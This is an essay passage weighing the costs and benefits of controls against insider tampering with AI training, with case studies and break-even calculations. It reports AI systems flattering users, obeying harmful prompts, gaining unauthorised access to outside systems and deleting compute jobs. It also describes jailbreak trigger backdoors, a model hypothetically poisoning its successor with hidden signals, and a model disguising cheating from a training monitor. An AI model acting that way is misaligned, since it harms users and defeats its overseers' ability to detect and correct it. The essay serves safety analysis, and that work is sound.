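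A safety-minded company may also hesitate because it wants a lead so that it can stop and test a dangerous model without a rival overtaking it. If it is 30 days ahead and uses nine of them on training controls, it has 21 left for everything else, including work on accidental misalignment. The controls protect only its own models. If the delay lets a less careful rival take the lead, the company will have increased the danger it was trying to reduce, because the world's most capable model will come from a company where an insider could more easily have altered it.

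This is a good argument against expensive controls, but it is weak against a delay of one day a year. If two companies were so close that a day could change which was ahead, a hardware failure could change it too. Companies have also accepted much larger disruptions for security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had to pause its model training after an AI system broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that one company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. By comparison, reviewing every change at the 300-person company, at 15 minutes each, would take the equivalent of seven or eight people.

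Still, a company has to consider the combined slowdown from all its safeguards. People can defend almost any single safeguard as a small delay, but twenty that each slowed a company by 1% would together slow it by nearly a fifth.

A company could also lose its lead through a tampering scandal. It might have to withdraw the model, investigate, and retrain from a checkpoint it trusted. If this took three months, the company would lose about as much time as it would by reviewing one change in ten for a century. But this comparison will persuade only a company that thinks tampering is reasonably likely and would be discovered. A company with poor records might never discover the tampering, and would then keep its lead.

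A scandal might also hurt the company's rivals. IFP worries that a political backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, which would affect careful and careless companies alike. Each company has less reason to prevent a scandal when others bear part of the harm.

There is little public evidence that government and business customers pay extra for a model whose training they can trust, though they might, especially if the model will control weapons or move money. A customer can't see how well a company guards its training data, and a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one, so customers would probably need an independent auditor's findings before they paid more.

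A safety-minded company wants to be ahead because it expects to use its models well. The most persuasive reply for such a company is that if an insider has secretly changed the leading model's goals, the lead may instead help whoever the insider chose to benefit. Giving up a day a year to prevent this seems well worth it, though the same reasoning wouldn't justify giving up 73 days.

### What changes if everyone has to do it

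Suppose one company is 30 days ahead of another, and the controls delay any company that adopts them by nine days a year. If only the leader adopts them, its lead falls to 21 days after a year. If both adopt them, the lead stays at 30 days and customers get both companies' models slightly later. A foreign developer six months behind and without the controls would still catch up by nine days a year, or about 5% of the gap. Requiring the controls only for American companies would therefore remove most of the competitive disadvantage at home, but would not reduce the disadvantage against Chinese developers.

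The companies would also have to trust one another to comply, because any company that secretly skipped the controls would gain the nine days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He was talking about the speed of AI development, but verification matters just as much for controls that a company could drop in secret.

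Three initiatives from 2026 could help companies share the cost. None clearly covers the whole training process, though a new Illinois law comes closest.

### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

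The signers wanted the ability to slow or stop AI development but did not call for a pause, The Decoder pointed out. Anthropic had gone further in June, proposing a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

The signers' request is about the speed of AI development rather than tampering, but they wanted the option of gaining time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which could include training-integrity controls. If governments could slow every company at once, each could add such controls without falling behind. Checking that nobody was secretly training faster than agreed would probably also require trustworthy records of training runs, which investigators could use to look for tampering. But the signers wrote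 that the tools for pacing development don't yet exist, so a company that adds controls today can't rely on them to keep it from falling behind.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In December, officials met the six companies to set deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for its technical controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have had an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

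Shared deadlines mean that no company has to go first, but the commitments are weak. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could hire an auditor in December and give it little to do. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

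None of the accord's four layers of controls mentions employees who alter training data or code. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from hacking other systems. Monitoring alignment might reveal a clumsily planted loyalty, but tests of finished models often miss subtle ones. The board committee could help if a chief executive ordered the tampering, because auditors are supposed to report to it, but the auditors would first have to look for tampering.

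The six companies could close this gap fairly easily. They have agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards and best practices. If they included two-person approval for production data in the minimum standards due in January, all six would face the delay.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require audits by law. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. These requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend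 on the result.

An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have required developers to describe how they secured unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". This addressed part of the tampering problem, since it would clearly cover an employee who swapped one set of weights for another. Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed law lists practices to protect unreleased weights, but doesn't specify against whom.

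The wording less clearly covers an employee who poisoned the training data, because an authorised training run would then make the change to the weights. The bill's list of framework topics doesn't mention training data or code. A chief executive could also argue that a change was authorised.

The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain autonomous crimes or a model's escape from control. A chatbot that quietly favoured an investor wouldn't qualify, and a model whose loyalty helped someone prepare a coup might not either.

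Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but an unauthorised change to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a secret loyalty before anyone was hurt might therefore have no duty to report it. That could change if the model had deceived the company to evade monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks, which may exclude a data engineer who notices something odd.

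Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would take at most 0.2% of a year's revenue from a company that makes $500 million, so the fine alone may not deter a company that expects to gain much more by moving faster. A published audit that found serious failings could hurt more, because customers and rivals would see it.

The Accord and the Illinois law could work better together than alone. If the six companies agreed on standards for protecting training data and code, each could write them into its Illinois framework. From 2028, independent auditors would check whether the companies followed them, and the state could fine any company that broke its own rules. Each company would then have some evidence that its rivals were accepting the same delay.

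## What do the controls give a company if no insider ever tampers?

The controls would help a company catch and trace its own mistakes, but most of this benefit comes from records, tests and comparisons between versions. Limits on who can change what would have done little about the training errors that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted. In most of these cases, authorized people had approved the change, or nobody knew anything was wrong.

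The controls may also protect a company against outsiders, people who steal an employee's account, and AI systems that interfere with training. Only some of these benefits have been documented, and the rest have only been argued for. This matters because any real saving reduces a control's net cost, even if no insider ever tampers.

### Errors that companies have admitted

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. About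 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The model ended up with the wrong goals even though no insider had tampered with anything. Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's written rules for its models include a section against flattery.

Anthropic found two data errors while testing Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. Early versions would obey almost any system prompt, including one that told the model to shop for weapons-grade nuclear material in a simulated black market. Anthropic then discovered one of the errors: it had forgotten to include the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem, but Anthropic doubts that the omission was the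 only cause and had to change several other parts of the training too.

The second error let unwanted data into Opus 4's pre-training. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment on deceptive models, and these ended up in the training data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. The model sometimes behaved as if the fiction were true. When a tester used the experiment's format to ask how it was doing, an early version reminded itself to prioritise the interests of Jones Foods, a made-up chicken company. This unintended behaviour looks a lot like a secret loyalty.

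A third kind of error has happened at both companies. Developers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, partly to catch bad intentions. If training also rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leaves out what it is doing. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had passed the reasoning to the software that calculates rewards. The error affected about 8% of the practice episodes in Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

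In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes an earlier and much smaller leak of this kind in Opus 4.6. Webull reports later leaks in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The fix either came too late for those models or was incomplete.

OpenAI built software to look for this kind of error in past training runs and found that it had made a similar mistake. The mistake occurred in 1.5% of attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but the reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the mistake taught the models to stop mentioning worrying goals.

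One training error made ChatGPT overuse the word "goblin". Its use of the word rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

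The habit also spread to conversations that didn't use that personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because later training reused answers the models had written. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but a slight preference for a particular person could presumably spread the same way.

Webull reports that a data bug caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that Anthropic had wanted it only to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training.

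The table matches each error to the controls. The last two columns involve some guesswork, because the companies haven't published everything about how the errors happened.

| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light | What would have prevented or shortened it | What would have done little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | About five days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring after release | A test for flattery that could block the release; keeping the previous model ready did shorten it | Access limits, a second approver |
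| Opus 4 missed a fine-tuning dataset | Part of training | Tests before release | Comparing the datasets used with the planned list | Access limits |
| Opus 4 learned from fictional transcripts | From pre-training on, with traces left after the fix | Tests of an early version | Data provenance and a filter for published experiments | Access limits, weight fingerprints |
| Anthropic's reward software saw the reasoning | At least three models | Anthropic disclosed it in April 2026 | An automatic test of the reward software | Comparison with an earlier model that had the same fault |
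| OpenAI's reward models saw the reasoning | Parts of the training of several models | An automatic scan of past runs | The same scan, run before or during training | Access limits |
| OpenAI's models overused "goblin" | At least five months | Complaints from users and staff, then a comparison of training outputs | Comparing each version's wording with the last, and acting on the result | Access limits, a second approver |
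| Mythos 5 learned behaviours it should have flagged | Part of training | Anthropic caught it during training | Checking a sample of the data before use | Access limits |

### Why approval rarely helps with honest mistakes

Access limits and two-person approval are designed to stop changes that a company doesn't want. OpenAI wanted the thumbs-up reward for a sensible reason, and its staff tested it and approved the release, so requiring another approval would probably have made no difference.

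A second reviewer might have noticed that Opus 4's dataset was missing, but only if they saw more than the usual list of changes, which wouldn't include a forgotten file. Software that compared the planned datasets with the files the training run had loaded would have been more dependable than a careful reviewer.

Tests before release are better suited to catching these errors, provided somebody acts on the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, its other test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

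OpenAI also noticed the goblins early. It measured the increase in November, but the numbers didn't seem alarming, and it didn't look for the cause until the habit had become much more obvious. By the time it found the reward that caused it, GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model had the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress it.

Comparing a model with its predecessor won't reveal a fault that both have, and Anthropic's models shared one. Redwood suggests testing for leaked reasoning more directly, by changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than chance would explain, the software that calculates it has access to reasoning it shouldn't.

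Redwood also suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of what the reward software received. If 8% of episodes had the fault, a sample of 100 would include at least one faulty episode more than 99.9% of the time. The earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of that size would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. A reader would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance, so only an automatic test is practical for faults that rare.

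Redwood estimates that noticing the larger leak would have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Two person-weeks would cost about $40,000 at the hypothetical company of 300 people, assuming $1 million a year per employee. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost less than a year of reviewing one change in ten at that company.

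The best evidence that checks catch honest mistakes comes from errors that were caught before they caused incidents. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training environments (the practice tasks and the software that scores them) for ways to cheat and for instructions that didn't match the scoring, and it found and fixed numerous problems. It hasn't measured how well this process works and knows that it missed some faulty environments. Still, a list of public failures leaves out the mistakes that controls caught, so it makes the controls look less useful than they are.

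A control can also duplicate work a company already does. Anthropic, for example, dropped a post-training data check because it added nothing to existing reviews. Companies already keep many training records and run many tests for ordinary engineering reasons, so a company deciding whether to add a control should count only the mistakes that the control would catch and its existing checks would miss.

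IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. A day per model is a modest delay, and the review could catch accidental faults as well as crude tampering. It would probably miss a narrow secret loyalty, for the same reasons that longer audits do.

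### Outsiders and stolen accounts

Opus 4 picked up a strange attachment to a chicken company from public text, without anyone breaking into Anthropic. The text was Anthropic's own, but an outsider could publish something similar on purpose. Data provenance and filtering could help in both cases. Anthropic's remedy is to put machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that it can exclude them later, but this works only for honest publishers, because an attacker wouldn't add the markers.

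Public text has also affected a released model's safeguards. Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher, posts jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X, where there were so many of these jailbreaks that, according to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee describes this backdoor as unintentional.

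Banerjee and Aarne describe another case as an attack, writing that Pliny backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. In Banerjee's own essay, however, Banerjee mentions the possibility that Pliny was secretly poisoning public repositories but reports knowing of no evidence for it. Pliny's intentions are therefore unclear, but the Grok case alone shows that text from outside a company can plant a simple backdoor in a commercial model.

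The evidence that outsiders can give a model a general political bias is much weaker. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles in a form that suits AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, and the chatbots cited Pravda sites mostly on narrow topics with few reliable sources. They may have found the sites through web search rather than in training data.

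Two-person approval offers little protection against outsiders of this kind, because these outsiders don't change anything inside the company. Provenance records are more useful, since a company that finds one poisoned page can use them to find the rest.

Banerjee suggests that a company with a trustworthy record of its training data could also feed the entire dataset back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the data contained a trigger, the model would encounter it and might reveal both the backdoor and the phrase that activates it. This would take a lot of computing, and investigators might still need to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for. The company also couldn't rely on the result if an attacker could have deleted the poisoned data from the record after training.

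The controls should help against stolen accounts, though this benefit is inferred rather than measured. A thief with one engineer's password can do whatever that engineer can do. If every change to production data needs a second person's approval, the thief has to steal another account or trick a colleague. Logs may also show changes made from the engineer's account while the engineer was on holiday, a sign that someone else is using it.

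Banerjee's own example is a hypothetical attack that would evade many of these controls. Chinese agents steal several engineers' credentials and use them to study the company's data filters. They then publish poisoned code that the filters will accept and wait for the company to collect it. Requiring a second person to approve changes would not stop them, because they never submit one. Restricting who can read the filters and testing the filters with known bad samples would each make this attack harder. If the thieves did want to edit a dataset, they could submit the change from one stolen account and approve it from another.

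### AI systems that interfere with training

Companies increasingly use AI models to write training data, which gives a misaligned model the chance to influence its successors. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic treats this as one of six main routes to serious harm and rates its own data review and monitoring as only a weak safeguard against it. Automatic filters cover much of the training data but not all, and the reviews are usually less strict for data used to train monitors.

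Something could also alter a small part of a dataset after it has been filtered. Fingerprinting the dataset as it leaves the filter and checking the fingerprint when training starts should catch such a change cheaply.

A cleverer model might leave much less evidence. It could put a secret signal in the instructions for generating synthetic data, then recognise the signal when it answered those instructions and add small amounts of poisoned data. The code needn't look obviously suspicious. Anthropic thinks this may be too difficult for Mythos Preview to do without revealing it in its written reasoning, but the leak in its training may have made that reasoning a less reliable guide. The company is reassured mainly by having seen essentially no sign that the model wants to corrupt its successors.

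Monitoring the training data has worked in some experiments. Anthropic built a model that planted bugs in code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behavior, but the company's training monitor detected the data used to produce it. The monitor did worse when Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise each kind of cheating and could read the monitor's reasoning between attempts. Mythos Preview got about 40% of the tested kinds below the threshold for a severe problem.

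Nobody has publicly documented a model deliberately poisoning its successor, so this benefit remains theoretical. Accidental interference is better documented. Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi also describes an incidental corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline in the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

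Access limits help much more with AI agents than they do with approved changes. An agent without permission to delete other people's compute jobs can't delete them by accident. Anthropic doesn't let Mythos Preview manage access controls, which at least makes it harder for the model to give itself more power. As agents take on more of the work, preventing their mistakes could become the best everyday reason to limit permissions, because a busy agent can make many mistakes before anyone notices.

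### Debugging, repeating results and evidence for auditors

Some published cases suggest that better records speed up debugging. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing training answers that contained the word with other answers to the same tasks, which it could do only because it had kept the outputs. Anthropic traced Claude's refusal of some AI safety research requests to an imbalance between two sets of training data. But no company has published how many hours better records saved it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

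Most of this benefit comes from ordinary logs. An engineer looking for goblins needs to know what the model wrote and how the reward scored it, and a log that an administrator could secretly edit would do just as well. Faster debugging is therefore a good reason to keep detailed records, but it gives a company little reason to pay extra to make them tamper-evident.

The case for reproducible results rests mainly on argument, but there is at least one useful example. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to find out whether the leaked reasoning had mattered, and found that the model's reasoning was as easy to monitor as before. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. To make a comparison like this, a company must know which data, code and settings it used, but it doesn't need to reproduce identical weights, which isn't yet possible for large training runs.

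Records have helped companies investigate incidents long afterwards. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident from January. These were records of tests rather than training, but training records could help in the same way, and having to show them to an outsider can make a company recheck them.

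The problem in the transcripts also went unnoticed for months. thezvi points out that Anthropic began its search only after the events at OpenAI. ai.rud.is reports that a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) went unnoticed for eleven months. Keeping records makes it possible to discover a problem late, but someone still has to check them.

Auditors also need companies to share the information they have. When Redwood's reviewer first read OpenAI's account of the leaked reasoning, the account lacked information needed to judge several key claims. OpenAI added answers to the most important questions, but the reviewer still thought the published evidence wouldn't convince someone who suspected the company of choosing only favourable facts. Tamper-evident logs are more useful here than in debugging, because an auditor could check that nobody had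 rewritten the entries. The auditor would still need access to the whole log, since a company could otherwise leave out unfavourable entries without changing the rest.

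## Is it reasonable to wait for a demonstrated case?

Waiting is reasonable for the most expensive controls but hard to defend for the cheapest. A control with a net cost of $8 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one trillion-dollar disaster every 125,000 years. Spending $1 billion a year on a control requires much better evidence of danger. The absence of a public case is weak evidence that the risk is low, because companies could easily miss or conceal tampering, and the most capable attackers may not have tried yet.

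### The break-even rule

A company should adopt a control if:

yearly reduction in the chance of harm × loss > yearly cost − yearly side benefits

Nobody can estimate well how much a control reduces the chance of harm. But the company can divide the control's net cost by the loss to get the break-even probability, then ask whether the reduction is plausibly larger. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends this approach to regulators who can't put a number on a rule's benefits. When the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, the costs exceeded the benefits it could measure by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department had to judge whether the other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having run over their own child, were worth that much.

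Suppose an AI company spends $20 billion a year. One control costs $20 million a year and saves $12 million by catching ordinary mistakes. A much stricter control costs $1 billion and saves the same $12 million.

| Yearly cost | Net cost | Break-even if society loses $1 trillion | Break-even if only the company's own $50 billion loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $8 million | 8 in a million | 1.6 in 10,000 |
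| $1 billion | $988 million | About 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in 100 |

All the dollar figures are invented, and $12 million in side benefits may be too high an estimate for a control that does little about honest mistakes. Without any side benefits, the cheap control would still break even at a very low probability, 20 in a million, if the loss were $1 trillion. The side benefits make almost no difference for the expensive control.

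Suppose insider tampering has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss over the next ten years, or about 1 in 1,000 each year. The cheap control would have to remove only 0.8% of that risk to justify its cost, but the expensive one would have to remove almost 99%, which no known control could do.

The rule can also count against popular measures. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied it to the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security by 2009. They calculated that the spending would be worthwhile only if, without any security measures, the country would suffer 1,667 attacks a year (more than four a day) like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010.

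The two loss columns differ by a factor of 20, so a control can be worth having for society but not for the company that pays for it. If the $20 million control cut the yearly chance of disaster by 5 in 100,000, it would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the company, which is less than its net cost. Banerjee and Aarne likewise doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary research and engineering funded. Waiting may therefore be in a company's own interest even if it is unsafe, which gives governments a reason to get involved.

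### Whether a huge loss can justify anything

Any control can look worthwhile if the assumed loss is large enough. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, even the billion-dollar control would break even at a probability of about 1 in a million. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a mugger who promises Pascal ever larger rewards for handing over some money. However little Pascal trusts the mugger, a big enough promise makes the deal look worthwhile in an expected-value calculation.

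People sometimes use the label "Pascal's mugging" too freely. The wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that it applies only when the probability is very small and the stakes are very high. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 isn't small in this sense. A chance of 8 in a million is harder to classify, and ignoring all chances below some cutoff doesn't work well. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who refuses to let tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate a decision runs into severe problems, such as ranking gambles with the same structure inconsistently.

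Sunstein suggests comparing a hard case with ones that people have already decided. According to Mueller and Stewart, regulators in several countries generally consider a person's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, and acceptable below about 1 in 700,000. The cheap control's threshold of 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000, is higher than the risks they usually accept. The comparison is loose, because one person's risk of dying is not the same as one company's risk of causing a catastrophe, but it suggests that safety policy normally deals with probabilities of this size.

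The best protection against inflated losses is to count only the harm that a particular control could prevent. Mueller and Stewart concede that security spending could be worthwhile if it routinely prevented nuclear attacks on cities, but argue that anyone worried about such attacks should spend on tracking nuclear material, not on measures that would hardly help against an atomic explosion. By the same logic, a rule that stops a junior engineer from slanting a dataset should be credited with preventing a scandal, but it should be credited with preventing a coup only if the slanted dataset could plausibly lead to one and the rule would also bind the people likely to attempt it.

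Huge potential losses also count against controls that create risks of their own. Suppose a control slows a careful company and thereby raises the yearly chance of some other catastrophe, one that would cost society $1 trillion, by 8 in a million. The expected harm is $8 million a year, which would double the cheap control's net cost.

A deeper objection is that all such numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, though they concede that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence. The break-even rule is less demanding because a company only has to judge whether the true value is above or below a threshold.

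But in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that people can do even this reliably when the risk is an unfamiliar catastrophe. Officials failed to anticipate that terrorists might use airliners as weapons, or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Farber also warns against deciding by the most likely outcome alone. A company might be 90% confident that a control would cut the yearly risk by only 1 in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that it would cut it by 100 in a million. The average reduction is 10.9 in a million, so the control passes the threshold of 8 even though it would probably be a waste of money.

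### What the silence proves

The lack of a public case is more reassuring if tampering is likely to come to light. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies, or 2%, have a tampered model. If one in five cases comes to light, the public learns of 4 and 16 stay hidden. The chance that a company with no known case has a tampered model is then 16 in 996, or 1.6%. If nine in ten cases come to light, only 2 stay hidden among the remaining 982 companies, and the chance falls to 0.2%.

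For a subtle loyalty, one in five seems closer to the truth, since audits do badly when the auditors don't know whom a model serves. Outsiders also learn of tampering only if the company discloses it. If the company notices half of all tampering and discloses 40% of what it notices, outsiders will hear about one case in five. Banerjee similarly argues that in sabotage generally, victims dislike publicity, attackers have no reason to seek it, and nobody hears about the most successful operations.

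The absence of known cases is better evidence against clumsy tampering than against careful tampering. Users noticed both of the unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, and the sabotage at ByteDance became public within months. If insiders often made crude attempts to retrain models, some would probably have become public by now.

The lack of a demonstrated case is almost no evidence about the attack that analysts fear most. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can automate AI research and so pass on a secret loyalty. If this is right, there would be very little to discover today even if the danger were about to become serious. The lack of cases would also impair judgement. Farber notes that an agency that approves risky projects for years without an accident may come to treat the risk as insignificant.

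Adopting the controls wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proved wrong, because they can say the measures worked if no attack comes and that the country needs more of them if one does. An AI company could partly avoid this problem by recording the suspicious changes its controls block. It could also have someone submit harmless test edits to see whether reviewers notice them, which would at least show whether the control works.

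### Reasons to act early

Some controls take years to build. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable governments, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that companies can't add secure buildings, specialised hardware or staff vetting at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so a company has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. This is a strong argument for starting early on such controls, but a weak one for dataset hashes and second approvals, which need no new buildings or chips.

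Even a short delay can be expensive if it comes at the wrong time. Suppose a company waits five years, then learns of a demonstrated case and needs 18 months to build the $20 million control. Waiting has saved it $40 million. If the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss is by then 1 in 1,000, and the control would halve that chance, the 18 months without it cost society $750 million in expected harm. The company would bear $50 billion of the loss, so its share of the expected harm is $37.5 million. For the company, waiting was about as good as acting.

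This example assumes that the first case leaves everyone able to respond. Davidson and colleagues worry that it might not, because the leaders of a successful coup could use AI to hold on to power indefinitely. A minor scandal might come first and serve as a warning, because some insiders would probably be too impatient to wait for the perfect moment. But if the most capable attackers do wait, the first serious attempt may come without warning.

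Discovering tampering late could also be very costly, even if the damage is reversible. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, researchers find that an AI coding agent has been adding flaws to American software for nine months. Nobody can tell which code is safe, so the government and private companies have to rewrite years of work. The scenario is fictional and its attackers are foreign spies, but an insider's tampering could cause the same confusion.

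If a company doesn't record how it trains its models, nobody can recreate those records later. Such records stay relevant for years, because companies reuse old datasets and use their models to write training data for later ones. In 2029, investigators may want to know who edited a dataset in 2026. Whenever the first case occurs, a company that starts keeping records only afterward will have none from the period before it, which matters most.

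Controls can also deter people before there is any demonstrated case. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, and that the most likely plotters start out with much smaller aims. Banerjee also treats deterrence as the goal and argues that it requires a believable threat of both detection and punishment. Deterrence should work better on opportunists than on foreign governments.

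A leader may also find it harder to abolish a rule than to avoid introducing one. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect more resistance if the safeguards work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. They add that leaders who don't yet know who will hold power have good reason to support limits on everyone. But a control can also disappear without anyone plotting against it, as Anthropic's discontinued data check did.

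### Reasons to wait

Without a real case, a company may defend against the wrong attack. It could spend years on approvals for datasets, and then an insider could swap the finished weights. A demonstrated case would show only one method that works, and people often respond to a shock with poorly chosen rules. Mueller and Stewart list airport measures that American officials later dropped, such as asking passengers whether they had packed their own bags. A company may choose better controls if it designs them calmly than if it designs them the week after a scandal.

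The controls could also displace more valuable safety work. Mueller and Stewart insist that an analysis should include what else the money could have bought. For the company in the example, $20 million is only 0.1% of its spending, but the few engineers who could build the control might otherwise work on accidental misalignment. Very strict isolation could also slow safety research more than other research, because much safety research needs broad access to the newest models. This is a serious objection to the billion-dollar control but a minor one to automatic logging.

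Some controls would probably become formalities over time, as approvals do when people click "accept" without reading. Waiting doesn't solve this, since a control adopted after a scandal could also become a formality once memories fade.

The best argument for waiting is that controls may become cheaper. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson thinks companies will probably track all their training data securely by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI will speed up the engineering. Suppose a system costs $100 million to build now but would cost $20 million in two years. Waiting saves $80 million, which is worthwhile if having the system for those two years would have cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss by less than 4 in 100,000. But Davidson also warns that companies may need to start building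 the infrastructure well before the danger arrives, and that they are more likely to be unprepared if very capable AI comes within a few years.

### Preparing now and activating later

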